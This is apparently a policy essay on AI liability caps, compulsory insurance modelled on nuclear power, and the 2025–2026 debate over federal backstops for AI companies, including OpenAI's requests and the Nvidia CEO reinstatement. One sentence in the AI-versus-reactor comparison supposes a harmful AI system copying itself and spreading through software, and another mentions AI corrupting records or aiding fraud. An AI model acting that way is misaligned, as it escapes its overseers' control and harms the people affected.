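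Regulation limits how far operators can cut back on safety if the liability cap weakens their incentive to maintain it. Operators need a federal licence to run a reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can keep an unsafe plant closed. A closure can cost far more than a fine. After a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in the early 2000s, the owner paid a fine of several million dollars but reportedly spent hundreds of millions on repairs and replacement electricity. Heyes argues that the cap makes safety depend more on the Commission, and is sceptical that regulators can ensure it.

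The industry also began to police itself after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practice, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. NEIL requires its members to join INPO. The Commission now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up each site, because it worried after the accident that owners might be unable to pay. NEIL is the only company that sells this cover.

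*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites research that found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) very effective. In one case, a utility ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The research attributes INPO's success to pressure from other operators, the threat of government action, and the knowledge that one bad accident would damage public trust in the whole industry.

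The shared pool gives operators another reason to watch each other. If all reactors are equally risky, the owner of one reactor can expect to pay 94 times as much for other owners' accidents as for its own. The German banks that paid for each other's rescues had a similar incentive. But shared liability evidently wasn't enough to produce INPO and NEIL, which appeared only after a meltdown, more than twenty years after Congress passed the Act and several years after it created the pool.

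The cap probably weakened operators' financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents, while licensing, the value of the plants and mutual inspection offset at least part of that effect. Insurers had paid about $522 million for claims and expenses from all nuclear incidents by the end of 2018. That is a good record, but it covers too few serious accidents to show how much the liability system contributed to it.

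### Copying the Act for AI

In a paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes a similar system for frontier AI developers. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be strictly liable for these events, up to a cap, and would have to buy insurance.

Trout argues for compulsory insurance because developers can't pay for the largest accidents, so liability alone deters them too little. The developers that move fastest may also be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for it in advance. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to offer enough cover. A single pool could pay for safety research without helping a competing insurer, and its customers couldn't leave if they disliked its inspections.

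Trout argues that a liability cap set well above a developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would be an improvement, despite the objection that a cap creates moral hazard. Bankruptcy, Trout points out, already limits what a developer can lose. Trout also suggests that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it more careful.

Given Shavell's result about insurers that can't observe care, this reply works only if the insurer charges careless developers more or controls how they behave. American Nuclear Insurers models how accidents could happen and sends engineers to inspect reactors, but reactors change slowly. An AI insurer would need to reassess its customers with each new model.

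*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that private insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if they worked together, but that larger risks, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or the collapse of critical infrastructure, would need other arrangements. These might include a mutual insurer for frontier developers, special liability rules, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. The paper has co-authors from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all of them endorse every claim.

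A mutual insurance pool for AI developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. Ninety-five reactors can raise $15 billion at $158 million each, but five developers would each have to pay $3 billion to raise the same amount. Arceneaux and colleagues found that even the nuclear utilities they examined could afford at most $20 million to $50 million per reactor each year. A serious AI accident might also lead governments to restrict similar systems, which would cut the other developers' revenue just as their premiums came due.

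A small pool does have an advantage, because each member bears more of the cost of its own accidents. The $300 million precaution in the earlier example halves a 1% yearly chance of $100 billion in harm. With a $15 billion cap shared equally by five developers, it would save the developer that bought it $15 million a year in expected premiums, compared with less than $1 million in a pool of 95. But the five developers together would save only $75 million a year, so they would have no financial reason to pay for it jointly.

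An insurer can usually treat a fault at one reactor as a problem for one site, but AI accidents are more likely to happen together. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one model could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day.

The United States also doesn't license frontier models as it licenses reactors. Refusing to insure a nuclear plant is a serious threat because the plant can't legally run without cover. An AI insurer would have that power only if the law required developers to carry insurance. INPO could also take its warnings to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Trout accepts that insurance can't fully replace regulation, so copying the liability cap without the licensing would leave out much of what may have kept reactors safe.

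*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Critics have objected that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve central control, physical limits and distinct catastrophic events. The paper replies that it is comparing AI with power stations, not weapons. This answers only part of the objection, because a reactor accident is also a distinct event, which happens at a known place and releases radiation that instruments can detect. If an AI system gradually corrupted financial records or helped many users commit fraud, a court would first have to decide whether this was one accident or thousands. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind should require.

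The possible size of the harm is also less certain for AI than for reactors, where engineers can at least estimate it. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant-by-plant estimates of the off-site economic damage from the most extreme accidents, which ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. The Fukushima accident cost more than $200 billion, so such estimates may not capture the worst case. A harmful AI system could copy itself or spread through software used around the world, so distance would not protect people as it does in a reactor accident.

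Finally, a liability cap adopted to help a young industry may remain after the industry matures. In a companion paper on a federal indemnity for AI, Trout recommends an expiry date or a gradual transfer of responsibility to the industry, and cites the Price-Anderson Act as a precedent. Under the Act, the federal indemnity for large reactors disappeared because the law reduced it automatically as the industry's own cover grew. The liability cap had an expiry date, but Congress could extend it. In 2021, the draft by Arceneaux and colleagues recommended a ten-year extension, and Congress later extended the cap by forty years.

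## What AI companies have asked for and what government has done

An act of Congress set out the terms of nuclear operators' protection. The record for AI companies consists mostly of letters, interviews, social media posts and anonymous briefings, nearly all since early 2025. This record is good evidence of what companies wanted and what officials wanted people to believe, but poor evidence of moral hazard, because a company racing its rivals might have signed the same leases and borrowed the same money without expecting government help.

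### Altman on the "insurer of last resort"

In a podcast interview in October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman whether the government would end up insuring AI, as it had insured nuclear power. Altman replied that the federal government is in effect the insurer of anything that grows big enough, whether or not it is on paper, and mentioned past financial crises. Given how large he expected AI's economic impact to be, he thought "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort". But he didn't expect it to write insurance policies for AI companies as it had for nuclear plants.

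Many people later read this as a prediction that taxpayers would rescue OpenAI. Altman said in November that he had meant a catastrophe, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure, not a company that had built too many data centres. Cowen's question about nuclear power supports Altman's explanation, although the reference to financial crises makes the first interpretation understandable.

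According to Altman, he was describing disaster relief rather than a financing guarantee. Such relief could create charity hazard. The interview shows that Altman expected it, but not that OpenAI had cut any precaution as a result.

### OpenAI's written requests

OpenAI had been asking for federal help for months. In March 2025, it wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in favour of "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles the US government can direct" for companies building AI infrastructure, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

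On 27 October 2025, Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent the same office a more detailed letter. He asked the government to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit that Congress had created for chip factories, to AI data centres, their servers and parts for the electricity grid. The credit repays 35% of the cost of a qualifying investment. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees to help manufacturers expand.

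In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, described the second request as one for loan guarantees or grants that could prop up OpenAI's own "risky investments in commercial data centers". The October request was for aid to companies that make equipment such as transformers and cables. OpenAI would have benefited from cheaper and faster supplies, but the government would not have promised to repay OpenAI's lenders.

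The public argument often treated three kinds of help as one, although they put the public's money at risk in different ways.

| Kind of help | Who receives it | When the public pays | Who bears the loss if a developer's data centre fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for one developer's data centres | The developer's lenders, and the developer through cheaper debt | When the developer defaults | Taxpayers, after any money the owners put in |
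| Loan guarantee for a chip factory | The chipmaker and its lenders | When the chipmaker defaults | The developer's owners and lenders |
| Tax credit for data centres | Any company that builds one | When the company builds, whether or not the project succeeds | The owners and lenders, for the part they financed |

A tax credit can finance a project that loses money overall, but it doesn't reward gambling the way a guarantee does. The $10 billion data centre in the earlier example returns either $16 billion or $2 billion with equal probability, for an average of $9 billion. A 35% credit would cover $3.5 billion of the cost, and private investors would pay the remaining $6.5 billion. The owners would therefore expect to gain $2.5 billion, even though the project as a whole loses $1 billion on average.

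A data centre certain to return $11 billion would earn the owners $4.5 billion, so they would choose it over the gamble. With a free guarantee on all their borrowing, they would choose the gamble. The credit costs the public money and encourages too much building, but it doesn't give the owners a reason to prefer the riskier of two projects, because they and their lenders still bear the loss when one fails.

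Aid to a chip factory creates moral hazard mainly at the chipmaker. It could also affect an AI developer if the factory expanded to fill that developer's orders. The government would lose money on its loan to the factory if the developer cancelled the orders, so officials would have a reason to keep the developer in business.

### Friar's remark and the denials

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, came closest to asking for a financing guarantee at a *Wall Street Journal* event on 5 November 2025. She was explaining how OpenAI could pay for a constant supply of the newest chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*, she said the company was looking for "an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" support. Asked what she meant, she described a "backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen".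 She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

She wanted one because it would make borrowing cheaper and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that a company can borrow. The second effect is more dangerous. If lenders who would normally finance 60% of the $10 billion data centre will finance 90% of it with a guarantee, the owners put in $1 billion instead of $4 billion. Assuming the government guarantees the debt in both cases, the smaller stake raises the owners' expected gain from the losing project from $1 billion to $2.5 billion.

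When the interviewer asked Friar whether OpenAI was discussing a guarantee with the White House, she said officials regularly asked for the company's views on the industry and that there was "nothing to announce". Late that evening, she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that both the private sector and government had to play their part in building industrial capacity.

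The correction is hard to reconcile with the exchange, since she had explained what a guarantee would do and confirmed that she meant a federal one. She may have been thinking aloud about a policy for the industry rather than announcing a request. Either way, her words show that a senior executive responsible for OpenAI's borrowing understood how valuable a guarantee would be.

OpenAI's remarks about government support can't explain the spending that had already made people nervous. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that OpenAI had by then signed about $1.1 trillion of agreements with chipmakers and cloud companies, including a $38 billion deal with Amazon announced two days before the remarks. An unspoken expectation of rescue could have influenced those agreements, but so could confidence in future sales, and the public record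 doesn't show how much each mattered.

Altman replied in a post on X on 6 November that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He wrote that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, and that OpenAI should fail if it made a mistake it couldn't fix. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States and had not formally applied for any. He also suggested that governments might build and own data centres, in which case the public should receive the profits.

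This denial is consistent with the October letter, which sought a tax credit for data centres and guarantees only for manufacturers. It is less consistent with the March letter, in which OpenAI favoured loans for companies building AI infrastructure without limiting them to chip factories.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded in a post the same day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that he didn't think anyone had really been asking for a bailout. He did offer other help, through easier permits and more power generation.

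On 7 November, unnamed US officials said that the administration had no plans to consider a financial backstop for AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). This signal was clear but not binding, because the officials were describing internal thinking and the administration could change its mind without repealing a law or breaking a contract.

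Sacks's argument also applied only to the failure of one company. Later in November, he cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI-related investment accounted for half of US economic growth. He wrote that a reversal would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". He did not propose a rescue, and the two posts are consistent because a government can let one developer fail while trying to keep investment in the whole industry high. But a lender could reasonably have concluded that help was more likely if many AI companies got into trouble at once. Farhi and Tirole's model predicts that a government will step in under those conditions.

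### Warren's letters and the pledges against a bailout

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, on 18 November 2025. She asked what assistance they planned to give AI companies, whether anyone at the White House had met OpenAI or other companies about a backstop, and whether officials had prepared a plan for "an explicit or implicit backstop". If they had, she wanted to know how taxpayers would share in the benefits. She asked for a reply by 1 December, but the White House did not respond, according to her office.

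Her accusation went further than her evidence. She wrote that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to save it. In the letter as published by the Senate Banking Committee, she relied on OpenAI's requests, its losses of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and the complexity of its deals. This evidence would also fit a company that needed a great deal of computing power and had to raise the money wherever it could. Matt Calkins, the head of the software company Appian, made a similar accusation to Quartz, saying that OpenAI was making big deals with so many partners that they would not want it to fail.

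Warren called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for critical industries, but she objected to using them in ways that let executives and investors keep the profits while taxpayers bore the risk.

On 29 January 2026, she wrote to Altman. By then, OpenAI had committed to spend nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years, and estimates put its losses for the third quarter of 2025 at $11.5 billion. She asked how the company would meet its commitments and in what circumstances it would seek a taxpayer bailout, and gave it until 13 February to reply. A precise answer would have been useful evidence of whether OpenAI expected a rescue, but no company has much reason to give one, because admitting that it expects a rescue would invite Congress to forbid it.

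Other politicians and campaigners, including the Revolving Door Project, have tried to rule out a rescue. Senator Bernie Sanders said in November 2026 that if AI companies fail, "Big Tech oligarchs must bail them out, not taxpayers" (quoted in Common Dreams, *‘Too Big to Fail’*, 2026).

### Public stakes, loans and contracts

By 2026, some of the discussion had moved from public guarantees to public ownership. Altman reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US public funds, which would transfer value from the companies to the public. If the government bought the shares instead, the companies would have new money to spend.

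President Trump was also interested in government stakes in AI companies, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in a conservative magazine that opposes the idea. His administration had already acquired stakes in Intel, US Steel, Westinghouse and smaller companies, many of them in rare earths, according to *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026).

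The terms of those stakes varied widely. In August 2025, the government took about 10% of Intel in return for $8.9 billion, most of it grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. At US Steel, it received a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions but gives the company no capital. The administration also secured 15% of Nvidia's revenue from selling some older chips to China. That arrangement takes money from the company but gives the government a financial interest in Nvidia's sales.

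Federal loans already help the industry indirectly. In November 2025, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy for 20 years. If Constellation defaults, taxpayers could lose money. Microsoft owes nothing on the loan, but it benefits from power that might otherwise have cost more or arrived later. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak made a broader version of this argument that month in the *Wall Street Journal* article "You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business".

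The government is also a customer. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's contract equals at most about one seven-thousandth of its $1.4 trillion in commitments, too little to support the company's finances by itself. A purchase at a fair price is not a backstop, but it would become one if officials bought services they didn't need in order to keep a developer in business. Nothing in these awards suggests that they did.

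None of this amounts to a promise to absorb a developer's losses. Subsidised electricity and federal contracts encourage companies to build more, as tax credits do. They might also lead lenders to believe that the government would not want its suppliers and partners to fail, but testing that would require data on borrowing costs.

### The removal and return of Nvidia's chief executive

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the US government to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip manufacturing, to AI data centers and servers. On 5 November, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal backstop could help finance AI infrastructure. She later said that OpenAI was not seeking one, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there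 would be no federal bailout for AI.

Nvidia's board at first refused to take Huang back, and its chair, Harvey Jones, told investors on 17 November that the company did not intend to reinstate him. Huang said that week that he would return if asked, and thousands of people signed a petition supporting him. *Nvidia's comeback bet* (Condon, 2026) reported that by 20 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen by a third since 9 November and the S&P 500 index of large US companies was more than 10% below its recent high. Investors feared that an AI bubble was bursting.

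Administration officials spent the weekend planning how to bring Huang back, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. Vice President JD Vance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped persuade the board, although Bessent had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia only days earlier. On Sunday, Trump posted that he hoped the board would rehire Huang. He also phoned in to a board meeting, according to a Semafor report cited in Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. Trump said only that he had been "represented" at the meeting and that he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them".

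The board voted unanimously on Monday 23 November to reinstate Huang as chief executive, president and a director. NVIDIA said it was confident, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", that his return posed no national security risk. It did not name the officials.

The assurances covered national security and criminal law. Trump said that the directors had asked for an assurance on national security and that the government had given one based on "everything we know". On criminal law, he cited the attorney general's confirmation that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). The *New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026), reported that Trump had pressed ahead despite concerns from his national security agencies.

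These assurances helped the directors, who could have faced lawsuits for rehiring someone the government considered a danger. *Trump's 'assurance' to Nvidia's board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a corporate governance expert who said Huang's return became inevitable once the board was no longer legally vulnerable. But a statement that the government has no evidence of a crime does not provide immunity or indemnity. Shareholders could still sue, Nvidia's internal investigation continued, and Trump urged the company to finish reviewing its compliance with export controls.

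### Why officials intervened

Trump gave economic reasons for backing Huang. He had staked the country's growth on AI, he thought the fall in the market strengthened his case, and he worried that a Chinese company might hire Huang. When CNBC asked whether the falling share price had influenced him, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term." Eight days after the reinstatement, he emphasized the market instead, saying that backing Huang had prevented a "market collapse" (Casiano and Sorace, 2026, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*).

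The fear of wider damage had some basis. The largest technology companies had spent roughly $800 billion that year on data centres and their equipment. Madhani and Rugaber reported that rising share prices had also encouraged wealthy households to spend more, and that some economists worried a longer fall in the market would slow growth.

Nvidia also finances its own customers. It has helped unprofitable AI companies buy its chips by agreeing to buy computing capacity and other services from them. Nvidia has warned that it may not need all the capacity it has promised to buy. Kathleen Brooks, an analyst at the broker XTB, told clients that Huang's return suggested "more of the same" financing, according to Condon. Nvidia therefore acts as a private backstop for some AI companies, and the administration helped restore the executive whom investors associated with that financing.

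Trump may have had other motives. Huang was an adviser to the White House and a large donor to the president's ballroom project. At the end of 2025, Trump held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia shares, although the White House says outside managers run his portfolio without his involvement. If loyalty or money influenced him, the episode is weaker evidence of what the government would do for a developer whose founder had no such connections.

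### Whether it was a bailout

Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the Monday, adding about $1 trillion to the company's market value, according to *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026). The S&P 500 rose 4.7%. Around midday, Nvidia's shares were still 4.1% below their price before the resignation, according to Singh's calculation in *Jensen Huang is Back. Nvidia Gained $1 Trillion*.

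Critics called this a bailout because the president had stepped in quickly to stop a fall in the market, and shareholders had gained. In *The NVIDIA Bailout*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) compared it to the emergency fixes of the 2008 financial crisis, but noted that Nvidia's finances were "exceptional". Sanders and Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, warned that the episode could lead to a taxpayer-funded rescue, according to Common Dreams. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026), published by Axios, similarly described a "too big to fail" push.

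There have been no reports that the government lent to Nvidia, bought its shares, guaranteed its debts or promised to cover its losses. Nvidia was solvent and not short of cash. The $1 trillion was a change in the company's market value, not taxpayer money. The intervention was not a backstop as defined here, although it may have led investors to expect one.

The rise in the share price doesn't measure that expectation, because investors were also reacting to the return of a manager they admired and the end of a leadership crisis. Elon Musk, for example, had argued that Nvidia would lose important supply deals without Huang because many were handshake agreements. A better test, following Acharya and colleagues, would be whether lenders to AI companies began to charge less for the same risk after 23 November.

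The episode may matter more for managers than for lenders. The government insisted on a new chief executive when it rescued AIG in 2008, but it helped Huang get his job back as Nvidia's chief executive after he resigned in a scandal. Trump explained that "we have to protect our geniuses". An AI executive who believed he was too important to lose might worry less about being fired after a serious mistake, as the model by Cordella and colleagues would predict. But Huang lost his job over his personal conduct and a possible security risk, not over reckless borrowing or an unsafe product, so executives may not expect the same help after those failures.

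Members of both parties criticised the intervention, and leading Democrats plan to investigate it when they take control in January, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia sparks bipartisan backlash on Capitol Hill* (Kight, Solender and Santaliz, 2026). Warren, who will chair the Senate Banking Committee, called the reinstatement "reckless". She wants the administration to tell Congress which officials gave Nvidia's board "input" and what they said.

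## Would a government rescue a failing AI developer?

The prospect of a rescue can encourage recklessness only if lenders or managers believe in it. The White House ruled out a bailout in November 2025, but President Trump's intervention at Nvidia a year later gave lenders and managers reason to doubt that the government would stay out of a crisis. Its decision would depend largely on how much a developer's failure would harm others and whether anyone else could take over the developer's work.

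Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than from an actual bailout, after which it might never regain investors' trust. The impression reassures partners who are deciding whether to sign long contracts, and it makes politicians more reluctant to withdraw their support. On this view, Sarah Friar's remark about a backstop hurt OpenAI because it forced the White House to say no. Leicht infers this strategy from OpenAI's interests and has no direct evidence that its executives planned it.

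### Size

In August 2026, OpenAI bought back employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion (Tiarsmith, 2026, *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?*). Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November, in the largest initial public offering on record. Its market value reached roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading (Associated Press, November 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

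A high market value is a weak reason for a rescue. When a share price falls, governments usually let shareholders bear the loss. Zitron, in *AI Isn't Too Big To Fail*, points out that Exxon Mobil made up about 5% of the S&P 500 in 2008 and lost value for years without a bailout. Leicht argues that governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic importance. The rescued carmakers employed many people in Michigan, a presidential swing state, whereas OpenAI has a small workforce, most of it in California.

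The flotation also makes Anthropic less likely to need help. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, it could raise almost $90 billion by selling new shares worth 5% of the company. But it would be most likely to need the money after a crash in AI shares, when it might not find buyers.

Debt matters more than market value, because lenders who lose money may default too. In spring 2026, Zitron noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had credit lines rather than large loans. Lenders agreed to $178.5 billion of US data-centre deals in 2025, about 2% of the nearly $9 trillion Americans owed on mortgages in mid-2008.

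The debt has grown quickly since then. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Myers West told senators in June 2026 that Morgan Stanley expected AI-related borrowing to exceed $500 billion that year. That would still be less than 6% of the 2008 mortgage total, but the comparison understates AI debt because it sets one year's borrowing against loans that had built up over decades.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to spending far more than that by late October 2026. Their commitments totaled more than $3 trillion, including leases of up to 30 years, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The Next Web also reported that Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. Zitron expects the biggest companies to survive even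 if demand for AI collapses. That is plausible for those with large profits from advertising, software or online shopping. Companies that have borrowed heavily to serve a few AI customers are in more danger.

### How losses would spread

OpenAI's contracts tie it to several of these companies. Myers West lists agreements to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and about $22 billion from CoreWeave. If OpenAI ran out of money, all four would lose expected revenue at once.

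Oracle has the most to lose. About 45% of its $664 billion in contracted future revenue depends on OpenAI, according to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026). Oracle owes $135 billion and has committed another $300 billion to leases and equipment. Dubitsky is very pessimistic about Oracle, but the rating agency S&P is worried too. In July, it cut Oracle's rating to one step above junk (debt with a high risk of default), according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026).

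赵's Chinese market report *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* says Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in a leading index of safer US corporate debt at the time, more than any other company outside finance. If further downgrades pushed Oracle out of the index, funds that track the index would have to sell those bonds. Other companies might then have to pay more to borrow.

CoreWeave is smaller and weaker. In October 2026 it was losing money and owed nearly $50 billion (Reuters, *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, 2026). In August, it arranged a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, although the customer contracts behind the loan last only about three on average (Global Data Center Hub, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, 2026).

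Suppose CoreWeave spent the whole loan on chips and repaid it in equal yearly instalments. After three years, it would still owe about $1 billion. If the chips lost 30% of their value each year, they would be worth about $900 million, and many of the contracts would have ended. CoreWeave would need new customers, and if OpenAI had failed by then, many other companies would also have spare chips to rent out.

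Chipmakers would lose money in a different way, because some invest in the developers that buy their chips. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it on that company's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales but has no more cash than before, because it has effectively swapped chips for shares. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker loses both the value of the shares and a buyer for its future chips.

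Some of the lending is hard to trace. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying publicly traded bonds, have become important lenders to data centres. Many projects borrow through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for one project, so the debt doesn't appear in the technology company's accounts. Myers West cites a May 2026 warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that private credit lacks transparency and often goes to weaker borrowers. In a crash, officials might not know which lenders were in trouble, and could decide it was safer to protect them all than to guess.

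Losses could also reach life insurers, whose customers already have a form of public protection. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) points out that many of the private equity firms behind these credit funds also own life insurers, which it describes as "dumping grounds for bad loans". When a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its customers' claims, generally up to a limit for each person. The funds collect the money from other insurers, which in many states can deduct some of it from their taxes. Taxpayers could therefore pay part of the cost of an AI crash even without a vote for a bailout.

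The guaranty funds would not save a failing developer, but they could encourage insurers to lend to it before it fails. Policyholders who trust the funds have less reason to ask how their insurer invests their money, so the insurer can make risky loans without losing customers.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who helped design the Obama administration's response to the 2008 crisis, thinks the links between AI companies are much less dangerous than those between banks. Asked whether OpenAI could ever merit a rescue, he said "Definitely not", because "they're not banks" (Harikrishnan A, 2025, *OpenAI’s Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble*). In 2008, banks, insurers and money market funds all held mortgage investments that they had thought were safe. Furman sees a closer parallel in the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, which led to a shallow recession.

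Furman advises OpenAI part-time on labour issues, and he spoke in December 2025, before the borrowing of 2026. Zitron agrees that no AI company is too big to fail but objects to treating the dot-com crash as mild. The crash pushed unemployment to 6%, and venture capital funds lost 90% of their value.

One large loss in July 2026 supports Furman's view. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet heavily on AI, was worth $45 billion at its peak. According to Dayen, its portfolio lost 67% in a month, and it sold nearly all its shares to the trading firm Citadel Securities. The fund found a private buyer even in a falling market, but it would be much harder to find one for Oracle's debts.

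### Whether others could take over

David Sacks's argument that rivals would fill the gap is strong if only one developer fails. In an article summarised in the Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn't have been more wrong*, Furman says that developers compete fiercely and that customers can easily switch between them. A business that relied on a failed developer's model would need to test its software with another model, but it could buy a similar service. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, adds that failure is a normal part of business in Silicon Valley.

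Most of the developer's assets would also survive its bankruptcy. Leicht points out that much of the money committed to AI is for data centres that haven't been built and chips that haven't shipped. Other companies could use the existing equipment, whereas a car factory is expensive to convert. Investors would lose much of what they paid, but a new owner could keep the chips and models running.

However, buyers might be scarce. Poolside, a small AI developer, planned a giant data centre with CoreWeave. The deal collapsed along with a $2 billion funding round, and Poolside couldn't persuade Google to take over the site, according to Zitron. Nobody rescued Poolside, which is unsurprising for a company with so few customers. But if Google didn't want the site while the industry was still growing, it would have even less reason to buy a similar one in a crash.

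Sacks's argument also weakens if several developers are in trouble together. Leicht doubts that OpenAI could fail while the rest of the industry did well, because so many companies depend on its deals and because many people treat it as a symbol of AI. Suppose lenders see a 5% chance of a rescue if a developer fails alone and a 50% chance if it fails in an industry-wide crash. If three-quarters of the developer's risk of failure comes from a crash, the overall chance of a rescue when it fails is

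25% × 5% + 75% × 50% = about 39%.

Lenders can therefore believe Sacks about a single company and still think they have a good chance of getting their money back. The 50% may be too high, though, because general support for credit markets might not reach a developer that had lost its investors' confidence.

### National security and public services

The US government guaranteed loans to Lockheed in 1971, which Leicht attributes to the company's importance to the armed forces. A developer could make a similar case. Trout notes that administrations of both parties increasingly treat frontier AI as critical to national security and the economy. But the Defense Department gave its 2025 contracts to four developers, which should make it easier to do without any one of them.

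Competition with China is a reason to keep a failed developer's engineers, chips and models in the United States, but it does not justify repaying the developer's investors if another American company can buy the business. The government might still need to spend some money during the bankruptcy, for example to guard the model weights against theft until the sale. The case for a larger rescue would be stronger if no American buyer could afford the business, or if its staff were leaving for foreign rivals.

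Leicht also thinks that a crash would undermine the strategic argument. Developers justify public support by predicting that AI will become enormously valuable. A developer that needed a bailout because it had missed its revenue targets would have to explain why anyone should still believe those predictions.

Bhardwaj argues in *If the AI bubble does burst* that AI companies could become as indispensable as banks once schools, hospitals and courts come to rely on them. The British government plans to use AI in all three. Bhardwaj gives no figures for how much they rely on it now, so the argument is mainly a reason to expect more pressure for a rescue in future. Even then, a government could keep a service going without saving the company that provides it. Britain has done this with failed train operators, taking over the trains while the owners lost their contracts.

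### The politics of a rescue

AI is unpopular, and Leicht expects a bailout to be unpopular too. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urge Democrats to refuse to bail out the industry and argue that doing so could help them build a lasting majority. A rescue that needed new money from Congress would have to overcome this opposition. The Federal Reserve can no longer set up an emergency programme to save a single company.

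But presidents also fear a falling stock market. Nvidia made up 7% to 8% of the S&P 500 in spring 2026, according to Zitron, and Sacks has cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth. Furman replies that technology shares are a much smaller part of household wealth than housing was before 2008, so a crash would reduce people's spending less than the housing crash did. The Nvidia episode suggests that Trump, at least, would act quickly if AI shares fell sharply. It doesn't show that he would spend public money, because restoring the company's chief executive required none.

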